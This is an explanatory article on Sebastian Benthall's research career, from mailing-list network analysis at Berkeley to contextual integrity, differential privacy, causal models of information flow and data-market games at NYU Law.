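# Sebastian Benthall: career and research from Berkeley's School of Information to NYU Law

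## Who is Sebastian Benthall, and how did he get from Berkeley to NYU Law?

Sebastian Benthall is a researcher at New York University School of Law who uses causal models, game theory and economic simulation to study privacy, data markets and the governance of AI. According to NYU Law's *People*, he is Research Director, Senior Research Fellow and Research Scientist at the school's Information Law Institute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Sloan Foundation, the Future of Life Foundation and Microsoft have funded him. He received his doctorate in information management and systems from UC Berkeley in 2018.

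The institute brings together law professors, fellows and students who work on information law. Its faculty director, Katherine Strandburg, specializes in innovation policy and information privacy, and its 2026–27 researchers include people who study competition, evidence, intellectual property and secure computation. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a former director, founded the Privacy Research Group, whose members commented on the economic part of Benthall's dissertation before he finished it.

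### Berkeley

In his first year at Berkeley's School of Information, Benthall worked with Professor John Chuang on what they called "Strategic Bayesian Networks". A Bayesian network is a graph whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others, and the strategic kind adds people who choose some of those quantities for their own ends. The paper dates from 2012, according to an online bibliography, *Sebastian Benthall*. David Wolpert, a scientist who had come across the work, then emailed to say that the computer scientist Daphne Koller had developed the idea ten years earlier. Koller called these graphs multi-agent influence diagrams. They are causal graphs that also mark several agents' decisions and payoffs, so each one describes a game. Benthall (2018) thanks Wolpert in his dissertation, *Context, Causality, and Information Flow*, and by then he had made Koller's diagrams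 central to his own theory.

His next project was empirical. BigBang, which he launched in 2014, is a Python toolkit that collects the archives of public mailing lists and prepares them for analysis. Open-source programmers organize much of their work on such lists and leave the archives open, so anyone can see who answered whom over many years. Benthall (2015), in *Testing Generative Models of Online Collaboration with BigBang*, took 13 lists from the SciPy, Wikimedia and OpenStreetMap projects and asked whether their networks of correspondents had grown by "preferential attachment", meaning that newcomers link up with people who already have many links. In the standard model, by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, a newcomer connects to person $i$ with probability

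$$P(i) = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of links $i$ already has. Two predictions follow. The share of people with $k$ links should fall off as a power of $k$, and the correlation between the link counts of connected people should approach zero as the network grows.

To test them, Benthall merged the addresses that seemed to belong to one person, then drew an arrow from each author to everyone whose emails that author had answered. On all 13 lists, a log-normal curve, the shape that results from multiplying many independent random factors, fitted the link counts better than a power law did, but the difference was not statistically significant on any single list. It came closest to significance on wikimedia-l, which had 1,729 participants (p = 0.07). The difference was significant only in the pooled graph of 9,576 participants (p = 0.01). Benthall acknowledges that pooling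 joins communities that barely overlap, which may have changed the shape of the curve.

The second prediction did worse. The correlation was negative on every list (−0.29 on the main NumPy list, −0.21 in the pooled graph, counting each pair of correspondents once per direction), and it did not noticeably weaken on the larger lists. Busy correspondents corresponded disproportionately with occasional ones. Benthall suggests that community leaders deliberately answer newcomers to encourage them to stay. He also acknowledges that some generic statistical process could produce the same pattern, and his data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

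BigBang's main audience was researchers who study standard-setting. They adopted the toolkit soon after its release, according to BigBang's *Motivation*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, does much of its work on open mailing lists. Shortly before an IETF meeting in London, Benthall told a mailing list that the BigBang community would use the toolkit at the meeting's hackathon to analyze the IETF's own archives. Version 0.2.0, which Data Activism announced, added estimates of participation by gender and better support for mailing lists from the IETF and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. The publications that BigBang lists as using the toolkit include a 2022 paper by Christoph Becker, Niels ten Oever and Riccardo Nanni on standards for lawful interception in mobile networks.

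In *Philosophy of Computational Social Science*, Benthall (2016) argued that the field can reach an objectivity that other social sciences lack. Following Immanuel Kant and the American pragmatist Charles Peirce, he took objective knowledge to be whatever all rational investigators would come to agree on. Modern mathematical proofs and algorithms meet that standard because anyone who follows the same steps from the same starting point gets the same result. Statistics connects algorithms to the world because, under a number of assumptions, Bayesian inference makes beliefs converge on the truth as data accumulate. Benthall called algorithms that carry out statistical inference "scientific algorithms" and defined computational social science as their application to society.

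He took on three groups of critics in the same essay.

- Martin Heidegger and Max Horkheimer had warned that technical reason improves our means and forgets our ends. Benthall replied that ends are a possible subject of computational study too, and that a mathematical ethics as secure as a proof would be a wonderful discovery.
- danah boyd and Kate Crawford had written that work with "Big Data" remains subjective. Benthall accused them of an ambiguity: the claim is radical if it puts quantitative and humanistic methods on a level, and banal if it means only that analysts interpret their results.
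- Feminist and other "situated" theories of knowledge hold that what people know depends on where they stand. He conceded this for individuals. Collectively, he thought, people can overcome it by checking one another's logic and gathering more data.

The last reply is the weak one. More data reduces errors due to chance, but if everyone records the wrong thing, a larger sample only makes them more confident in it. In BigBang, for example, Benthall treated a reply on a public list as a tie between two people, while noting the objection that the reply may address the whole list. Anyone who reruns his code will get the same graph but may still disagree about what its arrows mean.

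At the end of the essay, Benthall predicts that computational social science will displace storytelling as a form of explanation and shrink into a deep, narrow specialty like physics. Citizens would then be unable to follow the expertise used to govern them, so he proposes teaching computational statistics to everyone, as schools teach reading.

### New York and the doctorate

Benthall was supporting himself as a data scientist at Ion Channel, where John Scott and JC Herz kept him on while his doctorate took, in his words, "much, much longer than expected". Michael Tschantz, a computer scientist, rescued the degree by getting Nissenbaum to hire Benthall as a researcher on a DARPA grant. Tschantz also became his co-author and, by Benthall's account, taught him mathematical discipline. Benthall moved to New York and completed the Berkeley degree from there. Nissenbaum left for Cornell Tech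 in the meantime, though NYU went on administering the grant. Benthall's affiliations from around this time overlap. He signed the BigBang email as a research fellow of Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative, while an undated profile on Discourse lists him as a research scholar at NYU's Information Law Institute and Center for Cybersecurity and still a data scientist at Ion Channel.

The new job put him to work on Nissenbaum's own theory. Contextual integrity holds that privacy is the flow of information in line with the norms of the social context it belongs to, such as health care, education or family life. To state such a norm fully, one has to fill in five parameters:

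| Parameter | In a medical consultation |
|---|---|
| Sender | The patient |
| Recipient | The physician |
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The patient |
| Information type | Symptoms |
| Transmission principle (the condition on which it flows) | In confidence |

If the physician tells the patient's employer about the same symptoms for a fee, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle have all changed, and the presumption is that someone has violated the patient's privacy. A new flow may still be legitimate if it serves the people affected, wider values such as fairness, and the purposes of the context itself, which in medicine would include healing the sick.

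The theory is in tension with Benthall's confident claim in his 2016 essay that stopping data scientists from studying public data would one day look like denying people the right to see and think. Contextual integrity does not give blanket permission to study public data, since one of Nissenbaum's aims was to explain how people can lose privacy even in public.

Benthall, Nissenbaum and the privacy researcher Seda Gürses wrote a 2017 survey of how computer scientists use the theory, and it became a chapter of the dissertation. The dissertation's other main tool is the causal model, a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A researcher can fix one variable and follow the arrows out of it to work out what an intervention would change. Benthall used these graphs to define a flow of information, then combined them with Koller's diagrams to ask who gains from it.

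Benthall received his doctorate from Berkeley in spring 2018. Chuang, his collaborator from the first year, co-chaired the committee with Deirdre Mulligan, and the other members were Nissenbaum and David Wagner.

### Racial categories in machine learning

Later that year Benthall returned to the problem of what data record, this time with Bruce Haynes of UC Davis. Researchers on fair machine learning usually start from a protected label $A$, such as race, and test a program's predictions $\hat{Y}$ against it. One test, demographic parity, requires

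$$P(\hat{Y} \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A=1)$$

so that both groups receive a given prediction at the same rate. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, asked where $A$ comes from. Their example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and that critics charged with bias against Black defendants. The racial labels in that analysis came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida. People argued at length about the algorithm, and largely ignored how the sheriff's office had decided who was what.

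Benthall and Haynes hold that race is a status that institutions assign to people based on looks, class and ancestry. This status is unstable. The US census had a "quadroon" category in 1890, and in 2000 it let people mark more than one race for the first time. The status is also self-reinforcing, because labels sort people into different neighborhoods and schools, segregation gives them different chances, and the unequal results then seem to confirm the labels. A designer will therefore reproduce the inequality by ignoring race, but will help to entrench racial labels by using them.

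Their way out is to look for segregation directly. Sociologists commonly measure it with the dissimilarity index,

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|p_i - q_i\right|$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all white residents who live in tract $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of all Black residents who do. Suppose a town has two tracts, and 80% of its white residents live in one and 80% of its Black residents in the other. Then $D$ is 0.6, on a scale from 0 (no segregation) to 1 (complete). The index needs racial labels, so Benthall and Haynes sketch a replacement that starts from facts about each person's appearance, class and national origin, together with where the person lives. An unsupervised algorithm, one that learns without labels, looks for the traits along which neighborhoods divide. Designers can then apply a fairness rule to the "race-like" groups it finds.

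Critics replied in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019). They liked that the method ties its measure to a particular inequality, but thought it would be "a grave error" to replace existing racial categories with inferred groups. They also objected that the analysis covers only spatial segregation, which is a little unfair, as Benthall and Haynes meant their approach for social networks too. The first objection is serious. If an employer rejects applicants because it sees them as Black, an auditor needs to know whom it sees as Black, and a cluster of traits and addresses may not match. Benthall and Haynes do allow for recorded race, asking that every label come with a record of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. This seems the more usable half of their proposal. The other half requires collecting a good deal of sensitive data, possibly including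 photographs, which is odd for a privacy researcher to propose.

Others share their doubts about fixed labels. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticize rigid racial taxonomies in machine learning as US-centric and unfair to people of mixed race, and want research that moves beyond categorical variables.

### Economic modelling and AI

Benthall stayed at NYU and moved towards economics. He appears on an older NYU Law staff list as a Senior Research Fellow at the institute and an NSF Postdoctoral Research Fellow in Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences. The list mentions a book from 2021, so it dates from that year or later. He was studying how the personal-data economy interacts with finance and the production of ordinary goods and services, using heterogeneous agent models. These simulate many people or firms that differ from one another, whereas simpler models use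 a single average household.

He also worked as a research engineer for Econ-ARK, an open-source toolkit for building models of this kind, according to Phenomenal World's author note, *Sebastian Benthall*. His paper on software engineering in that project came out in 2020. The job was a natural fit because he had written BigBang and had already spent years writing research software for other people to use.

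Benthall's later work focuses more on AI. He has written about causal models as a basis for AI safety with Tom Everitt, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the incentives of AI systems, and others. In 2023 he and David Shekman published a paper on designing AI that meets fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care that a trusted agent owes to the person it acts for.

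## What did he find about privacy with Helen Nissenbaum and Seda Gürses?

Contextual integrity came out of law and philosophy, but since 2006 computer scientists have tried to build it into software. In *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science* (2017), Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum read 20 computer science papers to see how much of the theory those papers kept. They searched Google Scholar and two engineering libraries for computer science papers that named the theory, then followed later citations. They excluded papers that cited it only in passing or whose technical contribution they judged too weak.

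They asked four questions of each remaining paper:

- What kind of system does it use the theory for?
- What does it mean by "context"?
- Where do its privacy norms get their authority?
- Does it add anything to the theory?

Each of the three read every paper independently and filled in a template of eight prompts, such as which parameters the paper recognizes and whether it introduces new ones. They then compared answers and grouped them into themes. Nissenbaum was judging uses of her own theory and had co-written two of the 20 papers.

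### What computer scientists meant by context

The answers about context vary most. Benthall and colleagues coded each paper on five either/or scales, with these totals:

| One pole | Papers | Other pole | Papers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract (hospitals in general) | 8 | Concrete (one particular hospital) | 10 | 2 |
| Social | 10 | Technical | 4 | 6 |
| Stable | 14 | Arising from interaction | 6 | 0 |
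| Normative (norms are part of the context) | 9 | Descriptive | 11 | 0 |
| Modelled in advance | 9 | Derived from data | 10 | 1 |

For Nissenbaum, a context is abstract, social and normative. Only three papers use the word purely in that sense. She co-wrote two of them, and the third shares an author with one of hers, so no one outside her circle of collaborators adopted the full concept.

The others drew largely on context-aware computing, an older line of research on devices that respond to their surroundings. In that research, context means any information that describes a user's situation, typically location, identity and activity. Sensors that detect that a phone is in a meeting room still cannot detect who may repeat what people said there.

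One paper in the sample shows what this mixture gains and loses. Primal Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and logged 27 million requests by apps for protected data. About 75% came from apps the user could not see at the time. The team counted a request as a violation if it went against the user's expectations. This measure is useful, but it leaves out whether an app, such as a health app, should collect anyone's location at all, and what the company later does with the data.

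None of the papers based its design on the purposes of the social context, which is where the theory says norms get their authority. Eleven relied instead on what users prefer or expect, six on a list of threats and five on legal compliance, with some overlap. Four let users work out the norms together. Benthall and colleagues think these substitutes are understandable, because engineers can measure expectations and look up laws. But laws may be unjust, and users get used to intrusive technology.

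### Platforms that span several contexts

Seven of the papers concern social platforms, where the theory is hard to apply. It requires an analyst to identify the context and then check a flow of information against that context's norms. But friends, relatives and colleagues all use the same social network, so there is no single context to identify. The theory included little about how contexts relate to one another.

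Rula Sayaf and colleagues, whose paper is in the sample, give the example of a photograph that starts as a swimsuit advertisement and ends up among people who treat it as sexual material. The norms change even though the picture and its subject stay the same. If both audiences use the same platform, its designer needs to know whose norms apply.

Criado and Such tried to have software work this out. Their agent groups users by who talks to whom, learns which topics each group discusses, and warns a user who is about to raise a topic that the group rarely mentions. In simulations, it reduced inappropriate messages even when few users followed the norms. But frequency is a poor guide to propriety, since people seldom tell their friends about a serious illness even though it is proper to do so. The agent also has to store every past message, and Criado and Such do not discuss who may see them.

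Benthall and colleagues asked computer scientists to state where a system sits among its users, operators and outside companies, and to examine information flows to all of them. They said formal models should at least leave a place for the norms of each social sphere. They also wanted better ways to measure social norms, as distinct from individual preferences.

They argued that the theory needs to explain how to tell which sphere or spheres supply the norms for a concrete situation, what to do when those norms clash, and when a change in norms is legitimate. It should also cover stored data, since holding data for years can threaten privacy even if the data never flows anywhere. They tentatively proposed an "operator context" with its own roles and duties for the firms that run platforms, because designers tended to treat those firms as neutral channels.

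In his dissertation, Benthall drew the harsher conclusion that if norms belong to particular spheres, they cannot govern a platform that crosses spheres, and society must also protect itself through technical design, law and markets. This led him to look for a causal definition of information flow. The clash of contexts was still an open problem when he spoke to Clark and Mangalik in a 2024 podcast episode, *Contextual integrity and differential privacy*. His example was a university library that holds sensitive records a Native American tribe wants back, where the library's customs conflict with the tribe's.

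### Differential privacy and the US census

The survey's authors also noticed that none of the 20 papers used differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output of an analysis barely changes when one person's data is added or removed. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, set out to join the two. Rachel Cummings is a computer scientist at Columbia University. Formally, an algorithm $M$ is differentially private if, for any two databases $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one entry and any set of results $S$,

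$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta$$

Programmers achieve this by adding random noise. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance, often zero, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the guarantee. With $\delta = 0$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, one person's entry can make a result at most about 11% more likely. With $\epsilon = 8$, it can make a result almost 3,000 times as likely. The mathematics does not determine which value to use. Early theorists suggested values such as 0.1 or 0.01, while practitioners have preferred 1 to 8 because higher values require less noise, which makes the statistics more accurate.

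Contextual integrity has a different gap, because it treats a flow as the complete transfer of information about one person. This doesn't fit a machine-learning model trained on thousands of records, which has no single subject, or a noisy statistic, which conveys only part of what anyone supplied. The theory also includes no technique for preventing the violations it can be used to identify.

Benthall and Cummings add a sixth parameter, the "transmission property", to the usual five. It describes what the technology does to the data, for example "with Gaussian noise added" or "using public-key encryption". The existing transmission principle, such as consent or a warrant, remains normative. The two names are easy to confuse, and Benthall and Cummings mix them up in places.

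Their worked case is the file that the US Census Bureau publishes so that states can redraw electoral districts.

| Parameter | In the redistricting file |
|---|---|
| Sender | The Census Bureau |
| Recipients | Officials who redraw districts, and the public |
| Subjects | Everyone living in the United States |
| Information type | Race, ethnicity, age, census block, housing type |
| Transmission principle | Answers are compulsory, the law requires publication, and nobody may be identifiable |
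| Transmission property | Swapping, or differential privacy with stated $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ |

Before 2020, the bureau protected people by swapping individuals or their features within the database. It then moved to differential privacy, partly because its researchers had found, by Benthall and Cummings' account, that most Americans could still be re-identified after swapping. The change set off a legal dispute. The two methods look identical in the original five parameters, so the theory cannot express what the parties disagree about. The sixth row shows the difference, and both methods can then be judged on whether their figures are accurate enough for redistricting and whether they keep individuals from being identified. The paper cites research suggesting that swapping cannot do both. Differential privacy prevents identification if $\epsilon$ is reasonably small, and the argument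 is about whether its figures are accurate enough.

This also helps in choosing $\epsilon$. At zero, the file would contain no usable information, and at infinity it would have no protection. The ban on identifying people therefore sets a maximum for $\epsilon$, and the need for accurate districts sets a minimum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no value of $\epsilon$ meets both requirements, and legislators have to decide which one to relax.

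Benthall and Cummings do not calculate either limit or say which method the bureau should use. They cannot derive the upper limit from the law, which forbids identification without saying how small a risk counts as none. Their framework is still useful because it identifies what officials need to settle before they pick a number. Differential privacy also fits awkwardly with a theory that starts from people's expectations, because most people do not understand it and so have few expectations about it.

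On Clark and Mangalik's podcast, Benthall described follow-up work that models what each party gains from accuracy and from privacy, then tunes the noise directly. He suspected this approach had a drawback, since asking people how much they value their privacy might reveal as much about them as the data they want to protect.

### Tests of language models

People who test language models now cite the 2017 survey for the five parameters. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) turn them into a fill-in template in *PrivaCI-Bench*. They collected more than 6,300 cases from court records, company privacy policies and invented scenarios about the EU AI Act, and had GPT-4o fill in the template for each. The model being tested must classify the conduct in each case as permitted, prohibited or not covered by the relevant law. Another 147,840 multiple-choice questions test whether the model can identify the parameters.

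DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, correctly judged 91% of the cases under the EU's data protection law and 89% of those under the US health privacy law HIPAA, but only 73% of the AI Act cases. Giving models the correct parameters improved their judgments, especially on health cases, so the template helps, but it does not make up for missing facts. In *ContextLens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,228 of the benchmark's cases and found that nearly all lacked details that could affect the verdict. For example, a user's consent to a chatbot's terms may be invalid if the user is a child.

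A deeper objection comes from Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*. They checked nine earlier works against four tenets of the theory:

- Privacy is appropriate flow, as opposed to secrecy. One work complied.
- Appropriate flows follow the norms of a social context. None complied.
- A description of a flow needs all five parameters. Seven complied.
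- Someone must assess whether the norms themselves are legitimate. None complied.

Researchers adopted the template but ignored most of the theory, much as earlier researchers did in 2017. They used laws or survey answers in place of norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy, and patients may dislike a rule that doctors must report certain diseases even though it serves public health. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu add that models change their answers when a question is reworded or its options are reordered, and none of the nine works controlled for either.

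*PrivaCI-Bench* is not one of the nine, but it reuses data and methods from two of them, so the objection applies to it too. It even counts companies' privacy policies as examples of permitted conduct. On the podcast, Benthall complained that US firms outside regulated sectors can do almost anything if they write it into such a policy.

The easier answer is to claim less. A test of legal compliance is worth having under that name, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept work that is only inspired by the theory if it is presented that way. *PrivaCI-Bench* partly does this by putting "legal compliance" in its subtitle. The harder answer is to establish the norms through deliberation among researchers, officials and industry. Testers would then judge each new flow by the theory's own standards of legitimacy, and would also put every question to the model in several wordings.

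Some newer tests meet part of the demand. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) addresses the confusion of privacy with secrecy by checking whether models share information when they should, as well as whether they withhold it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that carry information between several live applications, a setting closer to the platforms that concerned Benthall and his co-authors. But *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) repeats the complaint that researchers use the theory's terms and encode fixed norms from laws, crowds or their own judgment.

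The critics are right about the gap, but the testers are only partly responsible for it. In a 2006 paper, Nissenbaum and a group of computer scientists expressed the norms of her theory in formal logic and checked the result against US privacy statutes, but left out the purposes of contexts. In one of the three surveyed papers that kept to her sense of context, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues also learned norms by polling people. In 2017, Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum asked theorists for a way to derive norms from concrete situations. Benchmark designers still need one if they want to do better than statutes and polls.

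## How does he model the flow and the value of data?

Some privacy laws define the information they protect by its topic, and others by its origin. FERPA, the US law on educational records, covers records "directly related to a student". The health privacy law HIPAA gives special protection to psychotherapy notes, which it defines by who wrote them and on what occasion. It explicitly excludes prescriptions from these notes. In his dissertation, Benthall argued that rules about topics are much harder to enforce, because what data reveals depends on what else the observer knows. For example, anyone who sees a prescription for an antidepressant can guess what the therapist's notes are about.

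In *Origin Privacy*, Nissenbaum, Benthall and colleagues give odder examples. People who buy carbon monoxide monitors are more likely to pay their credit card bills, while people who buy chrome-skull car accessories are less likely to. Target may have treated purchases of scent-free lotion and vitamins as a sign of pregnancy. It is unclear whether a rule protecting "health information" would cover records of such purchases.

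### Situated information flow

Benthall models information flow by combining ideas from the philosopher Fred Dretske and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, replacing the common picture of information as a fluid that moves between containers. Dretske held that a message carries information about anything a suitably equipped observer can learn from it. The observer can learn only because the world has regularities, which Dretske called "nomic", or law-like, associations. Pearl showed how to read such regularities off a causal model. Benthall defines a situated information flow as a causal flow that has nomic associations because of its place in a wider set of causal relations.

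His example has three variables. A teacher, Alice, ranks her students after a test, using class participation to break ties, and privately tells each student his or her own rank. Let $R$ be the ranking, $B$ her message to Bob and $E$ her message to Eve:

$$B \leftarrow R \rightarrow E$$

Eve learns that she came first, so she also knows that Bob came second at best. Benthall thinks it is ambiguous whether information about Bob flowed to her. There is no causal arrow between the two messages, so if Alice mistyped Bob's, Eve's would stay the same. But the messages are associated because both depend on $R$.

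He measures the strength of an association by mutual information,

$$I(X,Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

which is zero when two variables are independent. As an illustration, suppose the class has three students and every order is equally likely. Eve's message then rules out one of Bob's three possible ranks, which amounts to about 0.58 bits. In a class of 30, it amounts to about 0.05 bits.

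Benthall (2019) drew three consequences for policy in *Situated Information Flow Theory*, a security conference paper. He argued that restrictions on data transfers are more precise and easier to enforce than restrictions on information flow. In the classroom example, a school can check whether Alice forwarded Bob's message to Eve, but it cannot keep Eve from learning anything about Bob's rank unless it also hides Eve's own rank from her.

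He also argued that lawmakers must define categories of information relative to a class of observers and their reasonable background knowledge. For example, if Eve doesn't know that Alice breaks ties, she can't rule out that Bob also came first.

The last consequence is that companies learn the associations by combining data about many people, while the individuals never see the combined data. Benthall considers this asymmetry of knowledge one reason data processors are opaque and hard to regulate.

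A rule about transfers is enforceable largely because it ignores inference, so a shop could comply fully and still work out which customers are pregnant. A rule based on reasonable background knowledge is hard for legislators to define, because that knowledge changes whenever someone discovers a new correlation.

### Origin Privacy

"Privacy by design" means building protections into a system so that it enforces them automatically. Benthall, Tschantz and the computer scientist Anupam Datta asked how much a designer can achieve this way. They proposed Origin Privacy, which restricts data according to the chain of processes that produced it.

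Their "embedded causal system" model puts a computer system and its surroundings into one causal graph. Some inputs are sensitive ($S_H$) and others ordinary ($S_L$), and an attacker can see only the ordinary outputs ($A_L$). The model then gives two standards of security, where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of":

$$\text{Noninterference:}\quad A_L \perp S_H \mid S_L$$

$$\text{Semantic security:}\quad A_L \perp S_H$$

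Under noninterference, someone who knows the ordinary inputs learns nothing more about the sensitive ones from the output. Semantic security is stricter, because the output must reveal nothing about the sensitive inputs even to someone who knows none of the inputs.

A designer can secure noninterference by ensuring that no route inside the system leads from sensitive inputs to ordinary outputs, provided that attackers can't observe the system's inner workings or the later effects of its outputs. The proof of semantic security also requires that the sensitive and ordinary inputs not be associated in the outside world, which the designer can't control. For example, a hospital's software might keep psychotherapy notes strictly apart from prescriptions. The patient's illness has shaped both, so a list of prescriptions still reveals something about the notes, even though the software works perfectly.

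Benthall proves that these conditions are sufficient. He calls it a "conjecture" that a designer acting alone cannot guarantee semantic security, and this claim needs an exception for systems whose outputs don't depend on their inputs. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had already shown that a statistical database can't guarantee such secrecy against arbitrary outside knowledge. Benthall's model adds an account of where that knowledge comes from.

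Origin Privacy also helps separate the parts of a law that software can enforce from the rest. For example, a building might use cameras to count the people in each room and adjust the heating. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, defines personal data by topic, as anything relating to an identifiable person. Photographs of people who keep regular hours may well qualify, but the designer can't tell in advance. The GDPR defines biometric data partly by origin, as the result of specific technical processing. The system needs a database of known faces to identify anyone by face, so the designer can restrict everything that database feeds into. Origin Privacy is therefore a good guide to what software can enforce, though that may be much less than the law is meant to protect.

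### From diagrams to data games

So far the graphs show what someone could learn, without showing what the knowledge is worth. For that Benthall turned to Koller's multi-agent influence diagrams, which he had once partly reinvented. They contain three types of node:

- A chance node is an uncertain quantity, such as how much a customer would pay.
- A decision node is a choice that belongs to one agent. The arrows into it show what that agent observes before choosing.
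- A utility node is a payoff to one agent.

A strategy gives an agent a rule for each of its decisions. The rule selects a choice, possibly at random, based on what the agent observes. Once every agent has a strategy, the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network, which can be used to calculate each agent's expected payoff. The strategies are in equilibrium if no agent could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

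A data game adds a dotted arrow for the flow under study. The analyst solves the game once with the arrow ("open") and once without it ("closed"). The strategic value of the flow to agent $a$ is the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid \text{open}] - \mathbb{E}[U_a \mid \text{closed}]$$

with every agent playing an equilibrium strategy in each version. Benthall distinguishes this from tactical value, where only the recipient of the data adjusts and everyone else carries on as before. A sudden data breach has tactical value to the thief. Everyone knows about security cameras in shopping malls and has had time to adapt, so their value is strategic.

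Price differentiation, charging different customers different prices, is a simple example of a data game. Suppose one buyer values a good at 10, another values it at 6, and the seller has no costs. A seller who can't tell them apart does best to charge 6, earning 12 from both buyers instead of 10 from one.

| | Seller cannot tell them apart | Seller can | Strategic value of the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
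| Seller's revenue | 12 | 16 | +4 |
| Surplus of the buyer who values it at 10 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Surplus of the buyer who values it at 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the data creates no value and only moves 4 from a buyer to the seller. But if the second buyer valued the good at only 4, a seller without data would charge 10 and lose that buyer. With data, the seller would serve both and earn 14, and neither buyer would be worse off. Benthall's own example, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, combines the two effects. Data raises the total surplus by doubling the seller's expected revenue from 0.25 to 0.5, but it eliminates the average buyer surplus of 0.125.

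In another of his games, a flow helps both sides. A client consults an expert about which of two actions to take. There are two types of client, and exactly one action works for each. The expert knows which action suits which type but can recommend only one action. If the client doesn't reveal his type, the expert can give advice that is right for one type and useless to the other, and the client's action succeeds 75% of the time, compared with every time if he does reveal it.

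### When data crosses contexts

Each of these games takes place in a single setting. Benthall wanted to analyze platforms that span several settings, the problem that he, Gürses and Nissenbaum had found contextual integrity could not settle. He therefore joined two games. In one, a shop sets a price for each customer. In the other, an employer, lender or insurer decides whether to offer the same person a contract. The dotted arrow runs from the shop's price to the employer's decision.

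In his example, half the people are from a richer class and half from a poorer one. Richer people would pay 10 for the shop's product and are worth 1 to the employer. Poorer people would pay 1 and cost the employer 1. The shop knows what each customer would pay and charges just under that, so the price reveals the person's class. Anyone who gets the contract gains 1.

| Average payoff | Employer does not see the price | Employer sees it |
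|---|---|---|
| Shop, from sales | Just under 5.5 | Just under 5.5 |
| Employer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Richer person, from the contract | 1 | 1 |
| Poorer person, from the contract | 1 | 0 |

The employer would pay up to 0.5 per person for the pricing data. The poorer people lose the contract because of a sale they have no part in, and their loss doesn't affect what the employer is willing to pay. Economists call this effect on third parties an externality. Benthall concludes that information is a strategic resource rather than a good that people buy and consume, because selling it changes the game other people are playing. He also considers the data economy prone to market failure.

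The average loss to individuals depends on the employer hiring everyone when it has no data, which in Benthall's general solution it does as long as the average person is worth at least zero. In his example the average is exactly zero, so everyone gets hired only because Benthall assumes that an indifferent employer hires. If a poorer person cost the employer 2 instead of 1, an employer without data would hire nobody. Opening the flow would then get the richer half hired and leave the poorer half no worse off, so the same sale of data would benefit third parties.

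Harm to a third party does not always mean that the market has failed. A new shop can harm the shop across the street without making the market inefficient. In Benthall's example, the employer and the average person together get 1 whether the flow is open or closed, so the data only redistributes payoffs. The unchanged total also does not support his claim that the flow "corrects a market inefficiency" in hiring. Even with different numbers, the example would support the narrower point that a price agreed between two firms can leave out large effects on the people whom the data describes.

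His better argument for market failure is that customers can't tell which firms keep their data confidential, so careful firms can't easily charge for the care they take. George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market, where buyers can't recognize a good car and sellers of good cars withdraw. Benthall suggests this may be why US law imposes confidentiality on medicine, finance and education instead of leaving it to competition.

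The value of data also depends on how people react to its use. An expert who sells clients' secrets gains tactically, but clients who find out may stop confiding in the expert. Benthall makes this point in words and does not solve the game. In his numerical example, the expert shares the client's payoff, so if all clients stopped revealing their types, the expert would lose 0.25 per client. Selling would then benefit the expert only if the data brought in more than that.

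### Regulatory CI

In *Regulatory CI*, Benthall and Ido Sivan-Sevilla, who studies regulation at the University of Maryland, turned the method into a proposal for regulators and presented it to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The proposal describes a social context by its purposes, roles, types of information and norms, and by what people in each role want. It then uses a multi-agent influence diagram to represent an actual situation in that context. The norms are legitimate if the context achieves its purposes when everyone follows the norms and otherwise pursues their own ends. The proposal brings back the purposes that computer scientists had mostly dropped from Nissenbaum's theory.

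Since technology changes quickly, the regulator would keep revising its diagrams in three "learning cycles".

| Cycle | What the regulator learns | Who helps | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New risks | Which flows serve or damage a context's purposes | Companies, academics, civil society | A register of data companies, jointly built models, public comments |
| Monitoring | Whether companies follow the norms | Researchers on fellowships at the agency | Tracking by cookies and apps, changes to privacy policies, companies' internal records |
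| Review of the rules | Whether tools such as notice and consent work | Consumers, whistleblowers | Surveys, evidence of box-ticking |

Their example is Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that obtained data on 87 million Facebook users without their consent. Political campaigns used the data to profile voters' personalities and target advertisements at them. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla draw one diagram for the user, in which using Facebook has nothing to do with political advertising, and another for the advertiser. The advertiser's diagram adds two arrows, one showing that personality affects what people do on Facebook and the other that the advertiser sees what they do. With these arrows, each side's best strategy depends on the other's, but only the advertiser knows this. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla propose measuring voters' autonomy by the absence of this kind of manipulation.

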